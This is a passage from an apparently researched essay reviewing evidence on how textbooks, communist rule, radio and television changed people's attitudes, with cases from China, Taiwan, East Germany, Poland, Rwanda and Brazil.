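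*Curriculum, Political Participation, and Career Choice* (Li, Luo and Wang, 2025) studied the same reform with a nationally representative survey of college students. It found that the new curriculum raised the likelihood of joining the Communist Party by 14% and of getting a state-sector job after graduation by 15%. These results are compatible with the Peking University study, which found no clear effect on political behaviour. That study estimated an increase in Party membership of 2.7 percentage points in a sample where 27% were members, a relative increase of about a tenth, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The larger study suggests that the effects went beyond stated views and beyond one university. As in Nazi Germany, though, some people may have joined the Party for their careers.

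The students in the comparison who used the new textbooks had left school only about one to three years before the survey. The estimated effects are no smaller for those who had been out longest, but three years is short, and all of them still lived under the government that had written the books. The study therefore cannot show how much of the effect would remain when they were forty.

### Taiwan's 1997 reform

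The evidence from Taiwan covers a longer period. The Kuomintang, the party that lost the Chinese civil war and retreated to the island in 1949, used schools to teach children that they were Chinese. The old junior high history books had 16 pages on Taiwan and used "our country" mostly for China but occasionally for Taiwan. In September 1997 a new textbook series, *Knowing Taiwan*, gave first-year pupils a 116-page history of the island and treated Taiwan and China as separate places.

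Under the school entry rules, children born from September 1984 onwards got the new books, while those born in August got the old ones. *Curriculum and National Identity* (Chen, Lin and Yang, 2022) compares people born up to two years on either side of that date. It fits a trend line to the answers on each side and measures the jump between the lines at the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly between an August and a September birthday. The August children are a school year ahead, which could matter, but similar cutoffs in other years produced no such jump.

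National surveys from 2003 to 2005 asked 427 of these people, then aged 18 to 23, whether they considered themselves Taiwanese, Chinese or both. Among readers of the old books, 61% answered only "Taiwanese". The new books raised that share by an estimated 18 percentage points, a persuasion rate of 46%. On the bell-curve conversion used earlier, the increase is about half an SD, or twice the largest effect in the Chinese table.

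The estimate is rough because the sample is so small, with a 95% range of about 2 to 35 points. Leaving out people born in March, April and May 1984, who were unusually unlikely to call themselves Taiwanese, lowers the estimate to 13 points. The effect was concentrated among people who had taken the academic route after junior high school, which fits the idea that studying the text hard caused it.

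It was also larger in towns with fewer Hoklo, the ethnic group with the strongest Taiwanese identity (35 points, against 6 elsewhere). Chen and colleagues think that children who had heard less about Taiwan at home or in the street learned more from the books. In Germany, by contrast, Nazi schooling seems to have worked best where antisemitism was already strong. Perhaps an unfamiliar idea persuades people with no firm view, while a hostile one needs support from the family, but two cases are not enough to establish that.

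### What happened to the gap

The 2003–2005 surveys took place five to ten years after people had read the books, so the effect lasted through the rest of their schooling and, for some, into the start of working life. By 2010–2015, when the same birth cohorts were 24 to 33, the estimated gap was only 1 point.

| | Surveyed 2003–2005 | Surveyed 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Old books, "Taiwanese" only | 61% | 79% |
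| New books, "Taiwanese" only | 71% | 83% |
| Estimated jump at the cutoff | 18 points | 1 point |

Readers of the new textbooks continued to think of themselves as Taiwanese rather than partly Chinese, and readers of the old ones caught up with them. Taiwanese identity was spreading through the whole population, from 17% in 1992 to 60% in 2015, and what the old books taught increasingly conflicted with the views of the people around their former readers. The reform apparently gave some young people a view that most of them would have reached anyway.

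Retention, the share of an initial change still present later, is therefore misleading here. It is about 6%, although most of the people who had changed seem to have stayed changed. The later estimate is also imprecise, ranging from about -9 to 11 points. A lasting gap of 8 points would fit both sets of surveys.

The direction of the wider trend matters to anyone trying to shift a population over decades. *Knowing Taiwan* pushed in the same direction as the trend, and it probably made little difference to adults in their thirties. Nazi teaching was followed by fifty years of pressure in the opposite direction, and a gap between cohorts was still visible. The Taiwan case does not show how well an ordinary textbook's effect would last under such pressure.

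### Values or political attitudes?

Much of the change in China was in students' beliefs or attitudes rather than their values. Students with the new books were more likely to know that villagers elect their village heads. Someone who learns this may rate China as more democratic without changing how much they value democracy. The books also taught a particular meaning of "democracy", so a student could want it as much as before and conclude that China already had it.

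The survey did ask a question closer to a value, which was whether democracy is always preferable to other systems. The share of students who did not think so rose by 7 percentage points, but after adjustment for the number of questions tested, the rise could easily be due to chance. Two of the environmental questions should reveal a change in values because they asked students to rank goals. One asked whether the environment should be the nation's main priority, and the other whether it should come before growth. Neither answer moved the way the government wanted, but the books said so little about the environment that this is only weak evidence that textbooks cannot change priorities.

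The breadth of the shift, which covered views of officials, courts, corruption and markets, is the best argument for a deeper change. But most of those answers concern the same government, so more trust in it would explain them without any general respect for authority. Students with the new books were also more sceptical of markets, which is separate from trust in the government, and were about 5 percentage points less likely to have bought shares. That looks more like a general outlook, though the evidence on attitudes to markets comes from a single question.

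National identity in Taiwan is harder to classify. It is more general than a view on a policy, and one would expect it to guide other opinions, but Chen and colleagues found no clear effect on support for independence or for the parties that favour it. When people were asked to suppose that independence would not lead to war, strong support rose by 13 points from a base of 13%, just short of statistical significance. Fear of China may have kept the new identity from affecting people's politics. Chen and colleagues also found no clear effect on opinions about welfare, inequality or how much education girls and boys need, although some of those comparisons involved only 183 people.

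## Communist rule in Eastern Europe

From the late 1940s until 1989, communist governments in Eastern Europe ran the schools, broadcasters, youth organizations and most workplaces, and could end the career of anyone who openly objected. If a state can change its citizens' values at all, it should be able to do so under these conditions.

Most of the evidence comes from Germany. The Allies divided the country after the Second World War, and in 1949 the east became a communist state and the west a capitalist democracy. The two states reunified under the western system in October 1990. Researchers can therefore compare Germans who lived under different governments for four decades and have lived under the same one since.

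### What Germans expect of the state

*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used a large household survey from 1997 and 2002, which asked who should be responsible for people's financial security when they were unemployed, ill, old, in need of care or raising a family. Answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces", and the paper counted the two answers nearest the state end as support for state provision. It grouped respondents by where they had lived before German reunification and adjusted for age, income, education, occupation and family size.

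In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to support state provision, even though four decades of an intrusive state might have turned them against it. The model behind these figures assumes that opinion follows a bell curve, so its coefficients are shifts in standard deviations. The shift is about 0.4 on each question, roughly twice the typical effect of the Chinese textbooks.

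Some of the gap came from self-interest. Average income in the East was about 80% of the western level, unemployment was twice as high, and the eastern states received large transfers from the rest of the country. Adjusting for those transfers reduced the gap by about a quarter.

The gap was also much larger among older people. East Germans born in or before 1930 were 21 to 49 points more likely to favour the state than West Germans of the same age, depending on the question. Among people born after 1975, who were children or teenagers when the Berlin Wall fell, the gap was 3 to 11 points.

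The survey cannot show whether East Germans' greater support for the state came from propaganda or simply from being used to a state that provided everything. There is some trace of doctrine, since East Germans were 11 percentage points more likely than West Germans to agree that social conditions determine a person's possibilities in life, a basic Marxist idea. But taking this belief into account barely reduced the gap in support for the state.

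East Germans did not need to be loyal to the communist regime to share its view that the state should provide for people. In *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023) used later interviews to identify East Germans who had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990, which helped bring the government down. In 1997, even these protesters were clearly more in favour of state provision than West Germans on four of the five questions.

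### Has the gap closed?

Between 1997 and 2002 the gap narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About two thirds of this came from individuals changing their minds and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that the gap would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification.

Interviewers asked the questions again in 2017. The table gives the East–West gap in SD, calculated from the coefficients that Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln report.

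| State should support people who are | 1997 | 2002 | 2017 | Share of 1997 gap left in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 24% |
| Ill | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Raising a family | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 72% |
| Old | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 58% |
| In need of care | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 57% |

On average, about half the 1997 gap remained. Most of the narrowing had happened by 2002, except on unemployment. At the pace since then, the gap on illness would take another century to close. Such projections are unreliable, but the original forecast now looks too optimistic. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, about three quarters of the gap remained, so the later narrowing came mainly from generational replacement. Nobody asked these questions in 1990, so it is unknown how much of the gap at the end of communism remains.

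The same coefficients imply that West German support for state provision rose by about 0.2 SD between 1997 and 2017, while average East German support was about the same in both years. As in Taiwan, the comparison group moved, so the narrowing does not show that East Germans came round to the western view. A nationwide shift towards the state may have hidden a continuing decline in the East, but these surveys cannot show whether it did.

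There is some evidence that the difference reached the next generation. Among 867 Germans born between 1990 and 1999, those with at least one parent from East Germany were more supportive of state provision on all five questions. The difference was statistically clear on the question about families, borderline on old age and small on the other three. Being born in the East made no clear difference once parents were taken into account, and parents' own views predicted their children's. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln conclude that family matters more than surroundings. They may be right, but most people born in the East also have eastern parents, so the two influences are hard to separate in a sample this small.

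### Other countries and other doctrines

Other Eastern Europeans also wanted more from the state. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln cite Corneo and Grüner's comparison of six Eastern European and six Western countries in 1992, which found stronger support for redistribution in the East. They note that the comparison is limited because Eastern Europe may have had different cultures before communism and faced a more uncertain economy after it.

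In *Communism's Shadow* (2017), the political scientists Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker compared people who had lived under communism for different lengths of time. Citizens of post-communist countries were on average less supportive of democracy and markets than people elsewhere, and more supportive of state welfare. These differences grew with the number of years a person had spent under communism, and they grew more with adult years than with childhood ones. This counts against the idea that a regime has to influence people when they are young, which the results on Nazi Germany seemed to support.

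Gender equality was the exception. Communist governments promoted it for decades, but Pop-Eleches and Tucker did not find that longer exposure made people more egalitarian. Doctrine also had little success in changing attitudes to foreigners. Communist governments preached international solidarity, yet *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) cites research showing that East Germans who spent longer under communism are more opposed to immigration. East Germany had few foreigners, which may have shaped people's attitudes more than the slogans did. By contrast, people received state welfare as well as hearing about it. The doctrines that lasted may have been those that matched daily life, but these few examples are not enough to establish this.

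According to *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?*, Polish immigrants in West Germany in 1997 answered most of five questions about state provision much as West Germans did, while Russian immigrants favoured state provision more. People who leave a country are seldom typical of it, so this is weak evidence about those who stayed.

### Religion in East Germany and elsewhere

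The largest lasting change was in religion. In 1950 fewer than 8% of East Germans had no religion. By 1990 the figure was 69%, while in West Germany it had risen only from about 4% to 11 or 12%.

*Can the State Accelerate the Secular Transition?* (Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf, 2020) describes how the East German government pushed religious lessons out of state schools, ridiculed believers in its propaganda and threatened churchgoers' careers and their children's education. In 1954 it introduced the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ceremony for 14-year-olds, held at the same age and time of year as Protestant confirmation. After a year of classes, the young people pledged allegiance to the state in front of their families, received a book and were often allowed their first glass of alcohol. Few took part until 1958, when the government put heavy pressure on schools and workplaces. Around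 80% of 14-year-olds were confirmed at the start of the decade, but only 33% were in 1958. By 1960, 99% of the age group went through the *Jugendweihe*.

Communist rule could make East Germany less religious without making parents stop believing in God. A Protestant couple in 1958 might keep their faith but decide that their daughter's place at university mattered more than her confirmation. She would then grow up with little religious teaching and have little to pass on to her own children. Churches baptized 86% of East German babies in 1950 and 28% in 1970. In 1992, 32% of East Germans born in the 1940s said they had never had a religion, compared with 77% of those born in the 1960s.

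The penalties ended with the regime, but the churches did not recover. The rate at which people left them peaked just after the government fell, mainly because members now had to pay church tax. A small rise in baptisms did not last. In surveys of Protestants and people without a religion between 1992 and 2012, 55% of the East Germans did not believe in God, compared with 16% of the West Germans. Of all the changes covered so far, this one comes closest to a change in values that outlived its cause and reached the next generation, though it took much more than communication to produce.

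Official atheism was much less successful in Poland, Croatia, Bulgaria and Romania. The sociologist Paul Froese argues in *The Plot to Kill God* (2008) that the Soviet state largely destroyed organized religion and public worship, but that belief persisted. Many more Russians and Ukrainians called themselves Orthodox after 1991 than before, though few go to church regularly.

Stolz and colleagues offer several tentative reasons for the difference:

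- **Strength of the churches.** Most East Germans were Protestants, who on average practise less and identify less strongly with their church than Catholics do.
- **National identity.** Poles, Russians and Ukrainians could treat their church as part of the nation. After Nazism, German churches could not make much of national feeling.
- **Penalties.** The East German government applied pressure steadily and in small steps, which avoided creating martyrs. Clumsier persecution in Poland provoked resistance.
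- **Earlier damage.** The churches had already been through twelve years of Nazi rule.

These reasons are hard to separate, because East Germany differs from Poland on every one of them. Most Czechs were at least nominally Catholic before communism, yet their country is now among the most secular in Europe, so a Catholic majority was not enough to protect religion. Replacement ceremonies alone do not explain much either, since the Soviet Union also had secular weddings and naming ceremonies. In East Germany the ceremony probably worked because refusing it could keep a child out of university.

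The effect of official atheism in the other countries is also hard to judge. The sociologist David Voas has proposed that European countries all become less religious at about the same speed and differ only in when they start. Stolz and colleagues find that Poland, Hungary, Slovenia and the Czech Republic fit this pattern fairly well. That doesn't rule out an effect of communism, because the model allows each country its own starting date, so a sudden push by the state can look like an early start. East Germany, for example, fits well if we assume that its decline began decades before West Germany's, but church records show that it didn't.

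### Differences that predate communism

Becker and colleagues show that the people on either side of the border between East and West Germany, which followed the boundaries of old states and provinces, already differed before the war. All the German comparisons, however, assume that East and West Germans would have been much alike without communism.

| Before the division | Future West | Future East |
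|---|---|---|
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Blue-collar share of workers, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Women in paid work outside domestic service, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% |
| Communions per 100 Protestants, 1900–1910 | 55 | 39 |
| Births outside marriage, 1937 | 6.7% | 10.0% |

Migration then widened the differences. About a fifth of the East German population moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. The migrants were better educated than the West Germans they joined and more often self-employed, and in later surveys they wanted a smaller role for the state than people who had always lived in the West. Their move would have raised average support for a large state role in the East and lowered it in the West, even if propaganda had changed nobody's mind.

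Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that the gap in support for state provision was larger among people who had lived under communism for longer, and that individuals' views converged after reunification. An old regional difference would have had no obvious reason to start shrinking in the 1990s. Becker and colleagues accept that communism had a lasting effect on political preferences but think some studies overstate it.

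The age pattern is less decisive than it looks because the oldest East Germans, who had lived longest under communism, had also grown up in a more left-wing region and stayed when others left. People born after the Wall was built never had the choice to leave, although their parents did. For Germans born between 1961 and 1975, the published coefficients imply an average gap of about 0.27 SD in 1997, compared with 0.43 SD for all ages. The smaller figure is less open to this objection, but it may understate the effect on older people because the younger group spent fewer years under communism. Most, but not all, of the welfare result probably holds.

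Earlier regional differences and emigration explain little of the religious decline in East Germany under communism. Protestants in the East took communion less often before 1914, but people left the churches at nearly the same rate in both regions until 1945, and over 80% of babies were baptized in both until 1950. Stolz and colleagues calculate that even if every emigrant between 1949 and 1961 had been religious, emigration would have added only 1.7 percentage points to the share of East Germans without a religion, which rose by 17.6 points in those years. The earlier weakness of the eastern churches may still help explain why the campaign met so little resistance.

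Other differences between East and West Germans are weaker evidence of communism's effects. East Germans hold more egalitarian views about men's and women's roles, but eastern women were already more likely to have jobs in 1925, before communist rule. East Germans also trust other people less, which Becker and colleagues suspect partly reflects the weaker church life of earlier generations. Communism is more likely to have affected trust in institutions, because eastern and western levels converged after reunification.

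One study compares places within East Germany rather than East with West. It looks at the area near the inner German border, where the authorities forcibly relocated whole villages and watched residents closely. As Becker and colleagues report, the successor to the ruling communist party later won a smaller share of the vote there than elsewhere in the East, although communists had done better in those places before the war. This looks like a backlash, probably against how the government treated people rather than what it told them.

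### Polish schools after 1954

Schooling was only one part of communist indoctrination, and a Polish reform gives some idea of how much it mattered. After Stalin's death in 1953, the Polish government removed most Marxist-Leninist content from lessons while the country remained communist. *Long-Lasting Effects of Communist Indoctrination in School* (Costa-Font, García-Hombrados and Nicińska, 2020) reports that the ideology had reached even mathematics and physical education, and that removing it cut the average primary school week from 29 hours to 26.

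Children started school in the year they turned seven, so a child born in January started a year later than one born the previous December. If both were already at school when the reform came in, the younger one got an extra year of the new lessons. The economists compared such children and subtracted the usual advantage of being older in one's class, which they measured in children who started school after the reform.

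*Political indoctrination at school has a lasting impact on children's future prospects* (Nicińska, 2024) mainly examines education and work. It reports that each extra year under the reformed curriculum raised the chance of finishing secondary school by 1.15 percentage points, the chance of finishing higher education by 1.42 points, and labour force participation about fifty years later by 1.69 points. These results are weak evidence about values, since pupils might have done better simply because teachers spent less time on communist anthems.

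A separate Polish survey that asked about attitudes found that people with less indoctrination at school put more of the responsibility for their lives on themselves and less on the authorities, but were about as likely as others to hold left-wing views. That would fit the idea that living under communism shaped East Germans' politics more than lessons did. It is weak evidence, though, because the reformed schools still taught communist values and the comparison covers only a few years of school.

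## Hate radio and reconciliation radio in Rwanda

Researchers have measured the effects of radio in Rwanda that promoted mass murder and, later, reconciliation. In April 1994 attackers shot down the plane of President Juvénal Habyarimana, and extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government. Over the next three months soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, until a Tutsi-led rebel army defeated the government.

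Radio was most people's only source of news. The most popular station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), belonged to Hutu extremists and had been on the air since July 1993. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. They also made clear that the new government would not punish killing or looting, and that Hutus who refused to take part might count as enemies.

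### Hills that blocked the signal

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used a natural experiment to estimate how much these broadcasts added to the violence. Rwanda has many hills, which block radio signals. If two neighbouring villages are at the same height and the same distance from a transmitter, but a ridge stands in front of one, only the other can hear the station well. The villages should otherwise be much alike.

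RTLM's founders probably placed their two transmitters to reach as many Hutus as possible, so comparing places with and without reception would be misleading. Yanagizawa-Drott instead compared villages within the same commune, a local district, and adjusted for their distance from the transmitter, their altitude and how hilly they were. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from the land between the transmitter and the village, and were unrelated to the other village characteristics in the data.

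To measure participation in the genocide, Yanagizawa-Drott counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted in 1,065 villages. Nationally, the courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organized violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 for violence they committed as individuals. Full coverage by the hate station, compared with none, raised the number of people prosecuted in a village by an estimated 62–69%. A more typical difference of one standard deviation in coverage raised it by 12–13%. The state station, Radio Rwanda, was much less extreme, and receiving it made no clear difference, so the effect does not seem to come simply from having radio.

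Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of about 51,000 people in the genocide, 10% of participants nationwide, to RTLM. The estimated share is 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for individual violence, for which the evidence is weaker.

RTLM increased militia participation mostly through its reception in neighbouring villages. Of the roughly 22,000 militia participants attributed to RTLM, about 16,000 joined because other villages within ten kilometres could hear it, and about 6,000 because their own village could. Perpetrators told interviewers that militiamen arrived from neighbouring hills and pressed local men to join them, so RTLM could draw in people who had never heard it. The spillover estimate is very uncertain, however, and the true figure could be about a quarter as large.

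Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of violence. Where RTLM led to more deaths, fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone, so prosecutions would understate its effect. As a check, Yanagizawa-Drott used a household survey from 1999–2000 and found that women in villages with better reception had lost more of their children, particularly sons. The survey did not record how the children had died, but men and boys were the main targets of the genocide.

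### How much did RTLM matter?

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a summary of research published in 2007, Straus disputes the popular view that radio drove the genocide. In 2002 Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Only 15% of those who answered the question said that radio had led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that officials, local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them in person. Prisoners may not tell the truth, but one might expect those who lied to exaggerate the radio's influence.

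These answers fit Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates better than they first appear to. The perpetrators who said radio had incited them had committed more violence than the others and were more likely to have led attacks. If RTLM incited a few such men, and they recruited their neighbours, most participants would truthfully say that another person had persuaded them. Straus accepts that radio had "marginal" effects of this kind, and repeats that conclusion in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

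Straus also argues that the most extreme broadcasts came too late to have caused most of the killing, which took place before early May. In the surviving record, those broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. But only four of the 34 translated transcripts Straus analysed came from the first month of the genocide. In *Studying "Radio Machete"*, Richards, Baele and Coan (2019) criticize this reliance on whatever translations were available, and add that researchers have mostly neglected Radio Rwanda. Early broadcasts could also have encouraged killing without extreme language, by showing that the authorities approved.

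For a second argument about timing, Straus compared four guesses about RTLM's range with the dates on which violence began in different regions, and none matched well. One guess relied on court testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the northwest, was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. In Yanagizawa-Drott's data, which came from the government broadcasting agency, the Mount Muhe transmitter had a power of 1,000 watts. Another guess was based on the assumption that high, mountainous regions had poor reception, but because the stronger transmitter was on a mountain, they may have had some of the best. Violence started early in parts of the northwest, but that region was also a political base for the extremists, so the early start is only weak evidence for or against an effect of radio.

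*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) questions whether radio reception in a village shows how much its people listened. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and in other people's houses, and many farmed hillsides where the signal was better than at home. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what he had heard.

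The 2014 paper acknowledged that no data on listening existed, so its estimates describe the effect of coverage. Danning's examples are convincing, but they mostly suggest that the estimates are too low. If people in badly covered villages heard RTLM anyway, the comparison would understate the effect of listening. The errors could create a false effect only if they were related to violence for some other reason. Danning suggests that where people chose to live within a village might have caused this, but does not show that it did.

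Danning also tested whether knowing a village's radio reception helps predict its level of violence. The model correctly identified the more violent of two villages 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it, using data it had not been fitted to. This shows that radio explains little of why some villages were more violent than others. It is weaker evidence that radio had no effect, since a cause that adds 12% to the violence in some villages can easily be hard to detect among much larger differences.

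Another study that Danning cites found no link between RTLM coverage and killing when it compared whole communes, but that comparison loses the main advantage of the original design. According to Yanagizawa-Drott, coverage was better in the north, while violence was greater in the south because the north had fewer Tutsis to begin with and the rebels advanced from there. Comparing whole communes could therefore miss a real effect of radio. Danning accepts that RTLM probably influenced some killings.

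RTLM therefore probably increased participation, but the 10% figure could be quite inaccurate. It also doesn't measure the effect of communication alone, because the presenters' threats were credible when militias and soldiers were killing thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Commenting on an early draft of the study, Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) pointed out that such an estimate cannot refute Straus's view that the messages mattered only in a wider context of violence. The same broadcasts might have achieved very little in a peaceful country.

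None of this shows whether RTLM made its listeners hate Tutsis more. Perpetrators who listened to it held more hostile views, but they may have chosen the station because they already held those views. Many of the motives they gave Straus, including fear, obedience and the chance to loot, did not require a change in their opinion of their neighbours.

### A soap opera about two communities

Ten years after the genocide, the NGO LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera called *Musekeweya*, or *New Dawn*. In it, two communities fall out over land and government favours, and one attacks the other. The scripts never mention Hutus or Tutsis, because the censors would have objected. A young couple from opposite sides defy their leaders and start a peace movement, while wise characters explain how violence develops and how people recover from trauma.

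*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) tested *New Dawn* in a randomized trial. Paluck chose 12 communities: eight from the general population, two of genocide survivors and two of Twa, a small third ethnic group. She matched them in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to hear *New Dawn* and the other a soap opera about health and AIDS. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all. Every month for a year, researchers played four 20-minute episodes to each group. They asked the health groups not to listen to *New Dawn* at home, and promised them recordings of it at the end of the study.

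A year of listening did little to instill the beliefs the scriptwriters most wanted to teach. Listeners were no more likely than the health groups to think that violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were slightly less likely to believe that traumatized people can recover. Many had lived through the violence and trusted their own experience. One said the violence had come "like a sudden rain".

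*New Dawn* did change listeners' answers about how people should behave. They were more likely than the health groups to say people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about their traumas, and less likely to say it is naive to trust. The contrast with their beliefs was clearest on marriage between groups. They were no more convinced than the health groups that such marriages bring peace, but they were less likely to say they would tell their children to marry within their own group. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of giving that answer, the programme lowered the chance to about 40%.

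Paluck also observed how participants behaved when they thought the study was over. At a farewell party, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes and suggested that the group decide how to share them. In the health groups, someone usually proposed handing everything to the local authority, and the others agreed. The six *New Dawn* groups raised a total of seven objections to the first proposal and made seven comments about their ability to cooperate. The six health groups raised one objection and made one such comment.

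Something similar happened when people talked about trust. In private interviews, both sets of listeners said there was mistrust in their community. But when they spoke in front of their neighbours, 39% of the health groups' comments flatly denied it, compared with 7% in the *New Dawn* groups. The *New Dawn* listeners were more willing to admit the problem in public.

Paluck concludes that the programme changed perceived norms rather than personal beliefs. The evidence for this is good but not clear-cut. The questions about beliefs mostly concerned facts, such as how violence starts, rather than values. Nearly everyone already agreed with the programme on some of them, which left little room for change. A person who says "we should speak up" may also be reporting a personal conviction as well as a local norm. Answers to the question about mistrust, the most direct measure of how people saw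 their community, showed no clear change. Paluck randomized only 12 communities, so the results are less secure than 480 interviews might suggest.

### Government radio after the genocide

The government that came to power in 1994 also used radio to promote a shared national identity. In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) again used Rwanda's mountains to compare people with more and less exposure to these broadcasts. They measured the results with field experiments rather than relying only on what people said about reconciliation. People with more exposure placed less weight on ethnicity when thinking about others, trusted members of the other group more, and were more willing to meet them face to face.

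Real reconciliation is hard to distinguish from a show of it in a country where the state controls the media, as Blouin and Mukand acknowledge in the introduction quoted in *Is Kagame succeeding at nation-building?* (2018). Paluck notes that open discussion of ethnicity was also effectively forbidden. People who heard more government radio may just have known better what was expected of them. Blouin and Mukand conclude that the change was not cosmetic, and behaviour in an experiment is better evidence for that than an approved answer in an interview. But people's willingness to trust a stranger can still depend on what they think others now consider normal.

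Their result need not contradict Paluck's, because people can pay less attention to ethnicity without changing what they believe about it. A Hutu farmer might keep the same view of the country's history but no longer think of a new neighbour first as a Tutsi.

### How a public message coordinates people

The German evidence on denunciations suggested that radio did more than coordinate people who already agreed. In Rwanda, coordination could explain much of what happened. It works through what listeners expect of one another:

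1. A man hears on RTLM that the authorities want Tutsis killed and will not punish looting.
2. He knows the station is popular, so he assumes that his neighbours have heard the same thing and know that he has too.
3. He now expects many of them to take part. Joining looks safer in a crowd, while staying at home looks more dangerous because militias may treat him as a traitor.
4. He joins, and neighbours who see him go become more confident that others will.

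He does not have to think any worse of Tutsis at any point.

Suppose a village has 100 men, each willing to join an attack only if he expects at least 30 others to come. If a visitor privately tells each man the government's message, nobody joins, because no man knows that the others have heard it. If a loudspeaker in the market broadcasts the same message, all 100 may join.

An earlier version of the RTLM study, by Yanagizawa-Drott (2012), included a formal model in which mass media increase violence by helping people coordinate. In the later data, militia violence hardly rose with coverage while coverage was low, then rose sharply once a large part of the village could hear the station, which fits the model. But the estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive, and the same pattern could arise if neighbours who had all heard the message convinced one another that it was true.

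Arias (2018), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, separated the two explanations more directly, using a radio programme in Mexico about violence against women. Some people heard it privately, while others knew their neighbours were hearing it too. Arias found no evidence that private listening changed anything. Public listening increased both people's belief that others rejected such violence and their own rejection of it. So a message that changes what people think is normal may then change what they believe. A chatbot speaking to each user alone would lack this advantage, unless users knew that many others were hearing the same thing.

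Coordination can make a change either durable or fragile. Once a norm is in place, it can last without the broadcasts, because everyone who follows it gives others a reason to do so. But it can also collapse without anyone changing their mind. The men in the invented village would all stay at home if they heard that only 20 others would turn up, or that the authorities would now punish the attackers.

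Rwanda offers little evidence on which of these is more common. RTLM went off the air in July 1994 as the rebels won, so the effect of ending the broadcasts cannot be separated from the effect of defeat. Paluck interviewed people at the end of the year of listening, too early to show whether the new norms lasted. She suggests they might have lasted because participants discussed the programme with people outside the study, who could have taken up the norms themselves, or because people's beliefs might in time have come to match their behaviour. Blouin and Mukand's results come from a period when the same government still controlled the message. A harder test would be whether people kept trusting the other group after a new government, or a popular rival station, told them not to.

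## Films and television entertainment

Unlike *New Dawn*, which was written to teach, most films and television dramas are made to entertain, and few viewers expect an argument. But they can still show viewers a way of life they have never seen among their neighbours, or make a violent group look heroic. Researchers have linked entertainment to family size in Brazil, attitudes to wife-beating in India, votes in Italy and lynchings in the United States.

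### Small families on Brazilian television

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government had no policy of limiting births, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal. Meanwhile, television ownership rose from 8% of households in 1970 to 81% in 1991. Most of the country watched the evening soap opera, or *novela*, on Rede Globo, the dominant network.

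*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 Brazilian novelas shown between 1965 and 1999. Among the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. Families were small partly because a plot about four or five families becomes unmanageable if each has six children. Several of the writers also opposed the military government and used their scripts to spread new ideas about women's independence, but the novelas did not explicitly discuss family planning.

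The researchers estimated the effect on births from the gradual spread of Globo's signal, which covered 4 of 3,659 areas in 1970 and 3,147 in 1991. Globo first reached the more developed areas, where women already had fewer children, so the researchers measured how births changed within each area when the signal arrived, after subtracting the national trend. Births fell only after Globo arrived. The government also handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes it less likely that the timing followed local birth rates.

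The published version, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), concludes that Globo reduced fertility. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes its main estimate that Globo's signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or one fewer birth for every 200 women. That was 5% of the average, about the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling. Globo could account for only about 7% of the national decline in fertility.

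The yearly effect on births appeared soon after the signal arrived and stayed at a similar level for the next ten years, so it does not seem to have grown as people watched for longer. Families still kept getting smaller relative to those elsewhere, because the yearly reductions added up.

Globo had no clear effect on births among women under 25. In the 2008 version of the study, it reduced births by about 8% among women aged 25 to 34 and 11% among those aged 35 to 44. A typical case might be a woman with three children who decided against a fourth. The effect was also stronger among poorer and less educated women, who had fewer other ways to learn about small families.

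Television could have reduced births simply by giving couples something else to do in the evening. La Ferrara and colleagues looked for signs that the stories themselves mattered, and found several:

- **Names.** In 33% of the areas with Globo, the 20 most popular names for babies born in one year included the name of a main character from that year's novelas. In areas without Globo the figure was 8.5%.
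- **Age.** The effect on births was larger for women within about four years of the age of a leading female character that year.
- **Plot.** Births fell more in years after a heroine had risen in society.
- **A rival network.** SBT, the second-largest network, relied on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. Its arrival had no clear effect on births.

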